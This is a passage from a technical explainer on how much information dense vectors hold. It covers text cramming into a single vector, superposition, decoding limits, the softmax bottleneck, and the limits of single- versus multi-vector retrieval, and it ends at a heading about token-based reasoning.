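With R = 1 and s = 0.01, each entry has 201 usable values, or about 7.65 bits. Two entries can then distinguish 40,401 messages, and 1,000 entries can hold about 7,650 bits, compared with about 10 bits for a one-hot vector of the same length. If noise makes values less than 0.1 apart indistinguishable, 1,000 entries hold about 4,390 bits. Making the readings ten times coarser therefore removes fewer bits than halving the number of dimensions, which removes exactly half.

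### How much text one vector can store

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this capacity a language model can use. They kept the model's weights fixed and put a separate adjustable vector in front of each text, in the place of a token embedding. They then adjusted each vector until the model predicted every token of its text from the vector and the tokens before it.

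Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens in this way, with at least 99% of tokens correct. It reached the same length with fan fiction published after its release, so it wasn't simply recalling its training data. With randomly chosen words, it reached 792 tokens.

The number of tokens differs because a language model can already predict much of an ordinary text. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed, which was about 4,900 for books and 4,500 for random words, so the vector holds a similar amount of information either way. The model's embeddings have 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so the vector supplied only about 7% of what its format could store. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

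In this test, the model always received the correct earlier tokens. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Progressive Cramming*, then had the model write the text from the vector alone. With the correct earlier tokens, it got 99.96% of the 1,568 tokens right on average, but without them only 40%. One wrong token near the beginning can derail the rest. They then lengthened each text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce all of it unaided. By this stricter standard, a vector held 1,438 tokens on average, so the original figure was only slightly too high.

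Such a vector stores a text in a form that is hard to use for anything except reproducing that text. When Tarasov and colleagues placed it before multiple-choice questions, the model's accuracy fell, even when the original text was included. When the model had to write out its answers, it failed almost completely. *CoRoVA* (2025), which describes a system for completing computer code, reports that training a network to produce these vectors directly worked only for a small set of examples. The same text could lead to vectors that were far apart, and a slight change to a vector often made the model produce a completely different text.

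How much a vector can hold also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. The more layers they kept, the more text a vector could hold.

### Different meanings of "capacity"

Researchers use the word "capacity" for several of these counts, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven meanings in all. For a vector with 1,000 dimensions, the three counted here give very different answers:

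| What is counted | What sets the limit | With 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable messages | Dimensions, precision and noise | About 2⁷⁶⁵⁰ with 201 values per entry |
| Available directions | Dimensions and the permitted cosine | At most 1,111 for ε = 0.01, at least 22,000 for ε = 0.2 |
| Classes that can win the argmax | Precision and noise | No limit in exact arithmetic |

A vector's capacity can be measured by how many tokens it stores, how many directions it has available, or how many features a later stage can read from it at once. A large value for one of these implies little about the others. One vector can store 1,568 tokens, but it doesn't have a separate direction for each token, and reading it takes a model with eight billion parameters. We also can't infer from the number of available directions how many features a later stage can read at once, because interference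 between active features adds up.

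## Reading several concepts back out of one vector

Suppose a picture shows a bird with black wings and a yellow beak, standing in water. If the network stores each feature along its own direction, the hidden vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, which is 0 if the feature is absent, and wᵢ is its direction. There are M features and d dimensions. To read feature i, a linear decoder takes the dot product of h with a readout direction vᵢ:

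vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum of (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference. If ten other features are present with value 1 and each overlaps the readout direction by 0.1, the interference can reach 1, as much as the signal from a feature that is present.

Overlap between feature directions doesn't always cause interference, because the readout direction can differ from the feature direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The readout direction (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so a linear decoder recovers both exactly. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of readout directions can remove all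 the interference.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example stores two features in a single number, h. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so h = f₁ − f₂.

One decoder uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder reads them as p + h/2 and p − h/2. For p = 0.01, the two decoders give:

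| Features present | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.51, −0.49) |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.51) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |

A common score for such readings is R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues show that its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rarer, rising from about 0.89 at p = 0.1 to 0.99 at p = 0.01.

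The linear decoder scores exactly 0.5 no matter how rare the features are. When the second feature appears alone, the reading of the first is off by about half, and this happens as often as the first feature appears alone. Making both features rarer therefore reduces the error and the variance in the same proportion. A low score from a linear decoder doesn't show that the vector lacks a feature, since a ReLU may recover it almost perfectly.

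The cap of 0.5 is one case of a general limit. A bound that Shi and colleagues derive implies that if M features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder's average R² is at most d/M, which is 1/2 here.

Sharing the dimension reduces the error only if p is below 1/3. With the ReLU decoder, sharing gives a total squared error of 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature exactly and always predicts the average for the second, the total is p(1 − p).

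### Three features in a plane

Three unit vectors in a plane can be 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a positive value t, the dot products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the decoder recovers all three features exactly.

If the first two features both have value 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The decoder finds the right two features but halves their values. With values of 1 and 0.3, it gives 0.85 for the first and misses the second.

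A decoder designed for cases where at most two features are present and values are never negative can do better. It subtracts the lowest of the three dot products from all three, then divides the results by 1.5. In the last case, the dot products are 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65, and the decoder recovers the exact values of 1, 0.3 and 0.

No decoder can read back all three features at once. Their directions add up to zero, so the vector for all three features with equal values is the same as the vector for none, even though the directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

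### Networks that learn to share dimensions

A person chose the directions in both examples, but *Toy Models of Superposition* first clearly demonstrated that a network can learn such arrangements in training. Superposition means using overlapping directions to represent more recoverable features than a vector has dimensions.

The researchers made artificial inputs so that they would know the features. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of feature values x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. It then reads the features back along the same directions, adds an adjustable constant b for each (the bias) and applies ReLU:

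x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², multiplied by feature i's importance and added up over all features.

When the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance, it stored more of them when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

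Without the ReLU, the same network never shared dimensions between features. It kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were, because any extra feature would have interfered with others even when it appeared alone. A ReLU sets negative interference on an absent feature to zero, so it causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, although it lowers the readings of features that are present.

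In another test, with two features and one dimension, the researchers varied how rare both features were and how important the second was. Depending on these settings, the network left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Networks also tended to store features that always occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

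### Fractions of a dimension

When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features often formed small groups with regular shapes. To measure how much of a dimension each feature received, they used

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / the sum of (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature overlaps itself by 1 and the other two by −0.5, so it gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. Three such features fill the plane's two dimensions.

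| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same fraction a feature's capacity and prove that the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. They also explain that, at the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A very important feature reaches the maximum capacity of 1 before the benefit of adding more falls to that level, and an unimportant feature gets none because its benefit is always too small.

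In their own toy model, which has to output a weighted sum of squared features, sharing helps only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a value's variation comes from rare, large departures from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when the feature is present less than a third of the time.

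### What later work changed

The regular shapes may not be typical. The toy-model researchers suspected they were partly specific to their set-up, and Scherlis and colleagues found that features in their model formed one large, less orderly group.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the original toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. A theory that treats interference as random noise, without assuming any particular shapes, predicted the results well. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented a larger share, until they represented every feature. The width needed to represent them all grows roughly as k ln(M/k), where M is the total number of features and k is the average number present. Here that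 is about 265, times a moderate constant.

*Toy Models of Superposition* argued that if a layer stores a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step. Garg and colleagues point out that this combines two claims, that the vector is a sum of feature directions and that a linear decoder can read the features accurately. The first can be true without the second, as in the example with two features in one dimension.

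### How many dimensions recovery needs

Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions a network needs for one fixed linear decoder to read each of M features to within an error of ε. The decoder must work for every combination of up to k active features, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a number proportional to k² log M is enough, and that the minimum is at least proportional to k² log(M/k) / log k, which is nearly as large.

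The first part follows from counting nearly orthogonal directions. If no two directions have a cosine above ε/k, then k active features can't produce more interference than ε. Replacing ε with ε/k in the coin-tossing argument shows that 4k² ln M / ε² dimensions are enough. Telling 0 from 1 requires an error below 0.5, so a million features with ten active need at most about 22,000 dimensions.

The researchers proved that the k² is nearly unavoidable by showing that, with too few dimensions, any large group of features contains a pair where one's readout direction and the other's feature direction overlap by more than ε/k in magnitude. There are so many such pairs that at least one readout direction overlaps this much with 2k different features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together produces an error above ε. A similar proof shows that the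 k² is also nearly unavoidable for decoders that add a bias to each linear reading and apply a function such as ReLU.

The result is about the worst combination, though, and most combinations are much easier because positive and negative interference partly cancel. If a million yes-or-no features have random directions in 2,000 dimensions and a given ten are active, the chance that interference reaches 0.5 for any of the million is below 0.003%. When it stays below 0.5, a threshold at 0.5 reads every feature correctly. The limit on linear decoders still keeps their average R² here to at most 0.002 if the features are independent and equally common, because without the threshold, small errors on a million mostly absent features far outweigh the rare signals.

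A decoder can also use the fact that few features are active. Sparse optimisation searches for the feature values that reproduce h exactly with the smallest total absolute value. The rule for three features in a plane does this, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged, and the total is smallest when the lowest value is 0. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this method recovers every combination of k active features exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k). This result comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements.

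The table compares the two formulas with their constants left out, so only the growth is meaningful.

| Features (M) | Active at once (k) | Linear decoder, k² ln M | Sparse optimisation, k ln(M/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1,380 | 115 |
| 1 million | 100 | 138,000 | 921 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 2,760 | 253 |

Both formulas are logarithmic in the number of features, for related reasons. For a linear decoder, the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For sparse optimisation, the reason is how much information the vector has to hold. Identifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, and squaring the number of features only slightly more than doubles this. If each dimension holds a fixed number of bits, the number of dimensions needed grows in the same way.

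The number of dimensions a dense vector needs therefore depends mainly on how many concepts are present at once, and very little on how many are possible. Doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of possible features a linear decoder can handle for a given number of active features, k. If the list of possible features stays the same length, doubling the dimensions raises the number of active features the decoder is guaranteed to handle by only about 40%.

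Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions when many features are active, but for each vector it has to search the whole list of features, which a single ordinary network layer can't do. A vector with that few dimensions can therefore contain the information without the next layer being able to use it directly.

### Computing with features

A network also has to combine features into new ones, such as "black wings and a yellow beak". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing such combinations can take far more neurons than storing them. They studied networks that compute a list of these pairs from yes-or-no inputs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, storing M′ outputs takes a number of neurons proportional to log M′, while computing them takes at least a number proportional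 to √(M′ log M′).

The proof counts the different tasks the network must be able to perform. M′ outputs can appear in M′! different orders, and each order is a different task. The weights have to specify which task the network performs, which takes log₂(M′!) bits, or roughly M′ log₂ M′. For a million outputs, log₂(M′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with n neurons that each receive n inputs has n² weights, so at 8 bits per weight, a single layer would need at least 1,520 neurons. The number of neurons needed for storage is only proportional to ln 1,000,000, which is about 14.

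Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features under these assumptions, while the number they can store grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, using on the order of √M′ log M′ neurons. It makes no errors when at most two inputs are active, and its outputs can feed into another network of the same kind.

The limit applies to a design that must perform any task in the family by changing its weights. A network built for one task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that computes one output for each pair of M inputs, about M²/2 outputs in total, with a number of neurons that grows roughly as √M, ignoring logarithmic factors.

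*Toy Models of Superposition* trains a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network learned to use every neuron for several features and approximated the absolute values of more than 20.

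Shi and colleagues review later experiments that trained a 50-neuron network to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In the first study, the network had a lower error than it would have had by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which the researchers credited to superposition. But the target outputs also mixed the features slightly, and the advantage disappeared when a second team removed the mixing. A third study found that the network still handled only half the features when training minimised squared error. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, the network handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each.

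### Interference and the size of language models

A language model's loss (its average prediction error) falls in a regular way as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that interference is part of the reason. If many directions are spread evenly in d dimensions, the squared cosine between two of them averages about 1/d. Interference contributes to squared error through these squared cosines, so its part of the loss should halve when the model's width, d, doubles.

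The researchers tested this in a version of the toy model that let them control how many features the network represented. When it represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the features it left out occurred. When it represented all of them, the loss fell approximately as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster when the frequencies dropped very steeply from common to rare features.

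They then compared the prediction with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^a. The constant allows for the unpredictability of text and could differ between families and datasets. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the predicted 1 but below it by more than twice the margin of error. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind used to study scaling.

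The match doesn't prove that interference causes the improvement. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so some or all of the improvement could come from better processing rather than better storage. The researchers expect the loss from processing to fall at a similar rate, but they didn't model it. They also treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the final matrix that produces the logits. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/d, but random directions would give the same result, so this is weak evidence about what training does.

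According to Guo and colleagues, the loss in the toy model falls as 1/d only once the network is wide enough to represent every feature, and below that width it falls more slowly. Nobody has a reliable count of the features in a language model or of how many are active at once, so it isn't clear whether real models are wide enough. A stronger test would change the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

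## Where a single dense vector runs out

A language model's output layer gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, and many search engines give every document a score. Both usually compute these numbers as dot products with one dense vector, so a few thousand entries determine tens of thousands or millions of scores. The scores can't all vary independently, so some combinations of them are impossible.

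### The softmax bottleneck

Suppose someone runs a language model on many different texts, or contexts, and writes the logits in a table with one row per context and one column per token. The logit for context i and token v is the dot product of the context's final hidden vector and the token's weight vector:

logit(i, v) = hᵢ₁wᵥ₁ + hᵢ₂wᵥ₂ + … + hᵢ_d wᵥ_d

The first entries of all the tokens' weight vectors form a list as long as the vocabulary, the second entries form another, and so on up to d lists. Each row of the logit table is a weighted sum of these d lists, with the entries of that row's hidden vector as weights. The rank of a table is the smallest number of lists that can produce all its rows this way, so the logit table has rank at most d, however many contexts and tokens there are.

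Softmax barely raises this limit. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) explains that subtracting such a constant from each context's row changes the rank by at most 1, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities of a language have a higher rank, no model with d dimensions can match them all. Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018.

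A model with one dimension and three tokens can't always match two contexts at once. Suppose the correct probabilities for "tea", "coffee" and "milk" are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one context and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in another. The ratio of coffee's probability to milk's is exp(h × (w_coffee − w_milk)), where h is the model's value for the context and each w is a token's weight. In the first context coffee and milk are equally likely, and h can't be 0 because tea is more likely than either. Coffee and milk must therefore have the same weight, so they also tie in the second context, where coffee should be eight times as likely. The model could match either context alone, and a second dimension would let it match both. A model with d dimensions can match any d contexts because it can use a separate dimension for each. The bottleneck matters only when there are more contexts than dimensions, as there always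 are in real text.

The limit mostly affects unlikely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to approximate the most likely token's probability as closely as desired, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the m most likely tokens and shows that even a random output matrix can give them accurate probabilities for rather large m. A model may still be unable to match the exact pattern of small probabilities across the rest of the vocabulary. Distillation relies on small probabilities, but they seldom affect which token the model outputs.

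### Tokens that can never win

A token can also have a weight vector that never gives it the highest logit. For example, four weight vectors can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper, three at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside it. The hidden vector is an arrow, and the dot that lies furthest in the arrow's direction has the highest logit. Whichever way the arrow points, at least one corner lies further in that direction than the inner dot.

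Suppose the corners are (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the inner dot is (0.2, 0.4). Even the hidden vector (1, 2), which points in the same direction as the inner dot, gives the corners logits of 2, 3 and −5 and the inner dot only 1. The inner dot is 0.4 times the first corner plus 0.4 times the second plus 0.2 times the third. The inner dot's logit is therefore always the same weighted average of the corners' logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

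With more tokens, the triangle becomes the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the dots. A token inside the hull of the others can never have the highest logit, though random sampling can still pick it. When classes lie on a circle, every dot is a corner of the hull, so any class can have the highest logit. An inner token can also have the highest logit if the output layer adds a separate constant to each logit.

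*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports a search for such tokens in 150 published models. It found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and some in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from one collection with 512 dimensions. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text. Only two were recognisable parts of words, including "erecti", which came from misspellings and rare medical terms. The model could write the same words using other tokens, so the researchers expected little effect on translations.

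Such tokens are rare because, in many dimensions, points seldom fall inside the hull. Grivas and colleagues expected none beyond about 30 dimensions for 10,000 classes with random weights, and current language models have thousands of dimensions.

### Whether the bottleneck holds back current models

The rank limit could still make a model's probabilities less accurate. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the data and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a logit table of rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. He directly adjusted a hidden vector for each string and a vector for each token, without using a network to compute the hidden vectors.

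This table matched the counts far better than any of the trained models did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. So the rank limit does not explain the models' errors on these strings. But Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and a table covering many more strings might need a higher rank.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also slows down training. After each prediction, the training program computes a list of how much each logit should change. It then passes this list back through the output layer to find how the hidden vector should change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the list has 50,000 entries, while the hidden vector has a few thousand at most. In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this step lost 95% to 99% of the list's norm (its length as a vector).

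The surviving part is 14% to 31% as long as the original, not 1% to 5%, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the original's squared length. The lost part consists entirely of logit changes that no change in the hidden vector could produce. The signal that reaches the hidden vector is correct, but it can bring about only part of the desired change.

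Godey and Artzi measured the effect on training by building eight language models of about two billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about one sixteenth as much text. Even between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the average score on other tests differed by 0.55 points. But a lower rank also limits which probabilities a model can represent, and this experiment doesn't separate that limit from the effect on training.

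They therefore invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent it, but a model with 576 dimensions had more trouble learning it as they increased the number of symbols. With 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked properly. The larger vocabulary also gave the model fewer examples of each symbol, about 300 compared with 40,000 for the smallest vocabulary, which could explain some of the difficulty.

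### Searching with one vector per document

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual design for searching by meaning. An encoder turns each document into a dense vector in advance. When a query arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector, and the program returns the k documents with the largest dot products. This is fast because only the query has to go through a network at search time. A cross-encoder, which processes the query and a document together, is more accurate but must run once per document, so search engines generally use it only to reorder a short list.

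The table of scores, with a row for each query and a column for each document, again has rank at most d, the number of dimensions. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether, for a given d, there are sets of k documents that no query vector can place at the top.

The first version of the paper based its answer on sign rank, the lowest rank of any score table that is positive for every relevant document and negative for every irrelevant one. The number of dimensions needed is either the sign rank or one less. According to a later correction, the proof was right, but mathematicians had shown in 1985 that the sign rank depends only on k. For any number of documents, 2k dimensions are enough, or 2k + 1 if all vectors must have length 1.

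For k = 2, four dimensions are enough for a million documents. Give each document a number t, from 0.000001 for the first to 1 for the last, and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For a query that should return the documents numbered a and b, use the score

−(t − a)²(t − b)²

This expression is 0 for the two right documents and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴. The constant is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The coefficients of the four powers form the query vector.

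Ranking by these scores can take more precision than ordinary 32-bit or even 64-bit numbers reliably provide. If exactly one document lies between a and b, its score is only (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻²⁴ below theirs, so slight noise could reverse the order.

Weller and colleagues' revised limit therefore requires a margin. If all vectors have length 1, and every set of k out of n documents must be able to beat the rest by at least 2γ, then

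C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

To prove this, take two queries that return different sets. Each set contains a document that the other lacks, and each query must score its own document at least 2γ higher than the other query's document. This is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so there are at most that many query vectors.

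For a margin of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), the limit gives these minimum numbers of dimensions:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 dimensions. But the limit applies to a system that can return every possible set, and nobody would search for most sets of 1,000 documents.

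The true requirement may be well above these minimums. Weller and colleagues also tried adjusting document and query vectors directly, without any text, so that every pair of documents ranked highest for its own query. With 12 dimensions this worked for 46 documents but not for 47, and with 45 dimensions it failed at 626. A curve fitted to these results reaches 250 million documents at 4,096 dimensions, but this is a very long extrapolation. A handful of dimensions would be enough with perfect precision, so the failures reflect the training method and the need for a margin as well as the number of dimensions.

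### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues created a dataset called LIMIT to test real search models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of their 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

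The scores below are the percentage of relevant documents that a model ranked in its top two or top 100. GTE-ModernColBERT stores several vectors per document, and BM25 matches words.

| Model | Full LIMIT, top 2 | Full LIMIT, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embed (single vector) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embed (single vector) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
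| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Random guessing among 46 documents would score about 4%. Later multi-vector models have done better than GTE-ModernColBERT, and *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports 91.4% for its own model on the smaller version.

BM25 in effect gives each word its own dimension, so "apples" can't interfere with "figs". But like a one-hot code, it can't represent similarity between words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3, and dropped below the scores of most single-vector models.

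Dimension alone can't explain the single-vector scores. The 46 documents fit in 12 dimensions, and both Promptriever and Qwen3 Embed use 4,096, yet one scored almost three times as high as the other. Shortening the vectors did lower the scores, but removing most of a model's dimensions can lower its score even if it uses them poorly.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched, for each query, for a query vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Even DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions, had suitable document vectors. The query vectors produced by real encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% of the right documents, and often retrieved less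 than 25%.

This ceiling is optimistic, because the search for each query vector used the right answer and didn't require the right documents to outscore the others by a margin. In hundreds of dimensions, a direction that picks out two documents nearly always exists. Learning to find that direction from the words of a new query is harder. After training on 70% of LIMIT's queries, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered those queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for the rest, while GTE-ModernColBERT found 99.8%.

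Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network could do perfectly but that a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn. In that task, changing one word of a query can completely change which documents are relevant. Changing one word of a real query seldom has such a large effect, so the proof shows that such an obstacle can exist but not that it explains the scores on LIMIT.

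### Several vectors per document

A multi-vector model keeps a vector for every token of the query and the document. To score a document, it finds each query vector's largest dot product with any of the document's vectors, then adds up these values. Taking the largest value is not linear, so the rank limit doesn't apply to the resulting scores.

Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that using several vectors instead of one can make an exponential difference for queries that set several conditions and accept several alternatives for each. A shopper might want trousers that are black or brown, and made of denim or satin. In a simple single-vector code with one entry per attribute, black denim trousers get two matches, but so do cotton trousers in black and brown, which fail the material condition. A multi-vector query can use one vector per condition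 and count each condition only once, however many alternatives match. The denim trousers then score two and the cotton trousers score one.

Better single-vector codes can avoid this tie, but they need too many dimensions when queries have many conditions. In the proof, a query has m conditions with 4m² alternatives each, and an alternative can require that an attribute be present or absent. Single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one. With multi-vectors, the total number of values per document grows only as m⁶. This doesn't contradict the limit of 2k dimensions, because each query in the proof has an enormous number of relevant documents.

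Jayaram's *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) had already proved an exponential gap for approximating multi-vector scores. But a search engine only has to rank results correctly, and Agarwal and colleagues found that single vectors of moderate size can do that in Jayaram's example.

The new proof's setting is also far from any real search engine. Even with two conditions, each document has about 772 million yes-or-no attributes, and the collection includes a document for every combination of them. The proof requires a perfect ranking, and nobody has shown whether the exponential gap remains if a few mistakes are allowed.

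Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a more realistic test, ANDOR, with 50,000 products and queries that set seven to nine conditions. They used Jina Embeddings v4, which can output either one vector of 2,048 entries or a vector of 128 entries for each token. After they trained both outputs together, the multi-vector output found about twice as many of the right products in its top two and 62% more in its top 100. Because the two outputs share a network and training data, this is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models. But the multi-vector output for a 100-token description contains 12,800 numbers, over six times as many as the single vector.

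The researchers point out that five dimensions would be enough in principle, because each ANDOR test query has only two right answers. The test therefore shows that single-vector models have trouble learning such queries, not that 2,048 dimensions are too few to represent the answers.

### Dense vectors as inputs to later reasoning

All these limits arise because the next step takes one dot product per item. A network that receives the same vector can apply nonlinear layers to it first, just as a ReLU decoder can recover two features from one number when a linear decoder can't. So a poor score on LIMIT isn't evidence that a document's vector lacks the information. LIMIT's documents are about 100 tokens long, and Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce more than ten times as much text from one vector.

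Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when Weller and colleagues gave it the 46 documents as text. It had many vectors per document, though, so this result doesn't show whether a model could reason well from a single dense vector.

The retrieval limits do matter for a reasoning system that stores many earlier results and looks them up by dot product. If it keeps one vector per result, it may fail to find the right ones for a query with several conditions, even though each vector contains the relevant information. It could store several vectors per result, or search for each condition separately and combine the answers. Replacing each vector with a one-hot label wouldn't help, because the label would identify the result without describing it.

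The softmax bottleneck affects a reasoning system only when the system converts a hidden vector into token probabilities. A model that passes the hidden vector directly to its next step skips the output layer, so the bottleneck doesn't restrict what that step receives.

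## Language models that reason in tokens or in continuous vectors

A language model often writes out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. It generates these steps one token at a time, as it does any other text. The model turns its final hidden vector into probabilities, the program draws one token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A hidden vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Later steps receive more than the token, so the model doesn't discard almost all its work each time it produces one.

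### What the sampled token limits

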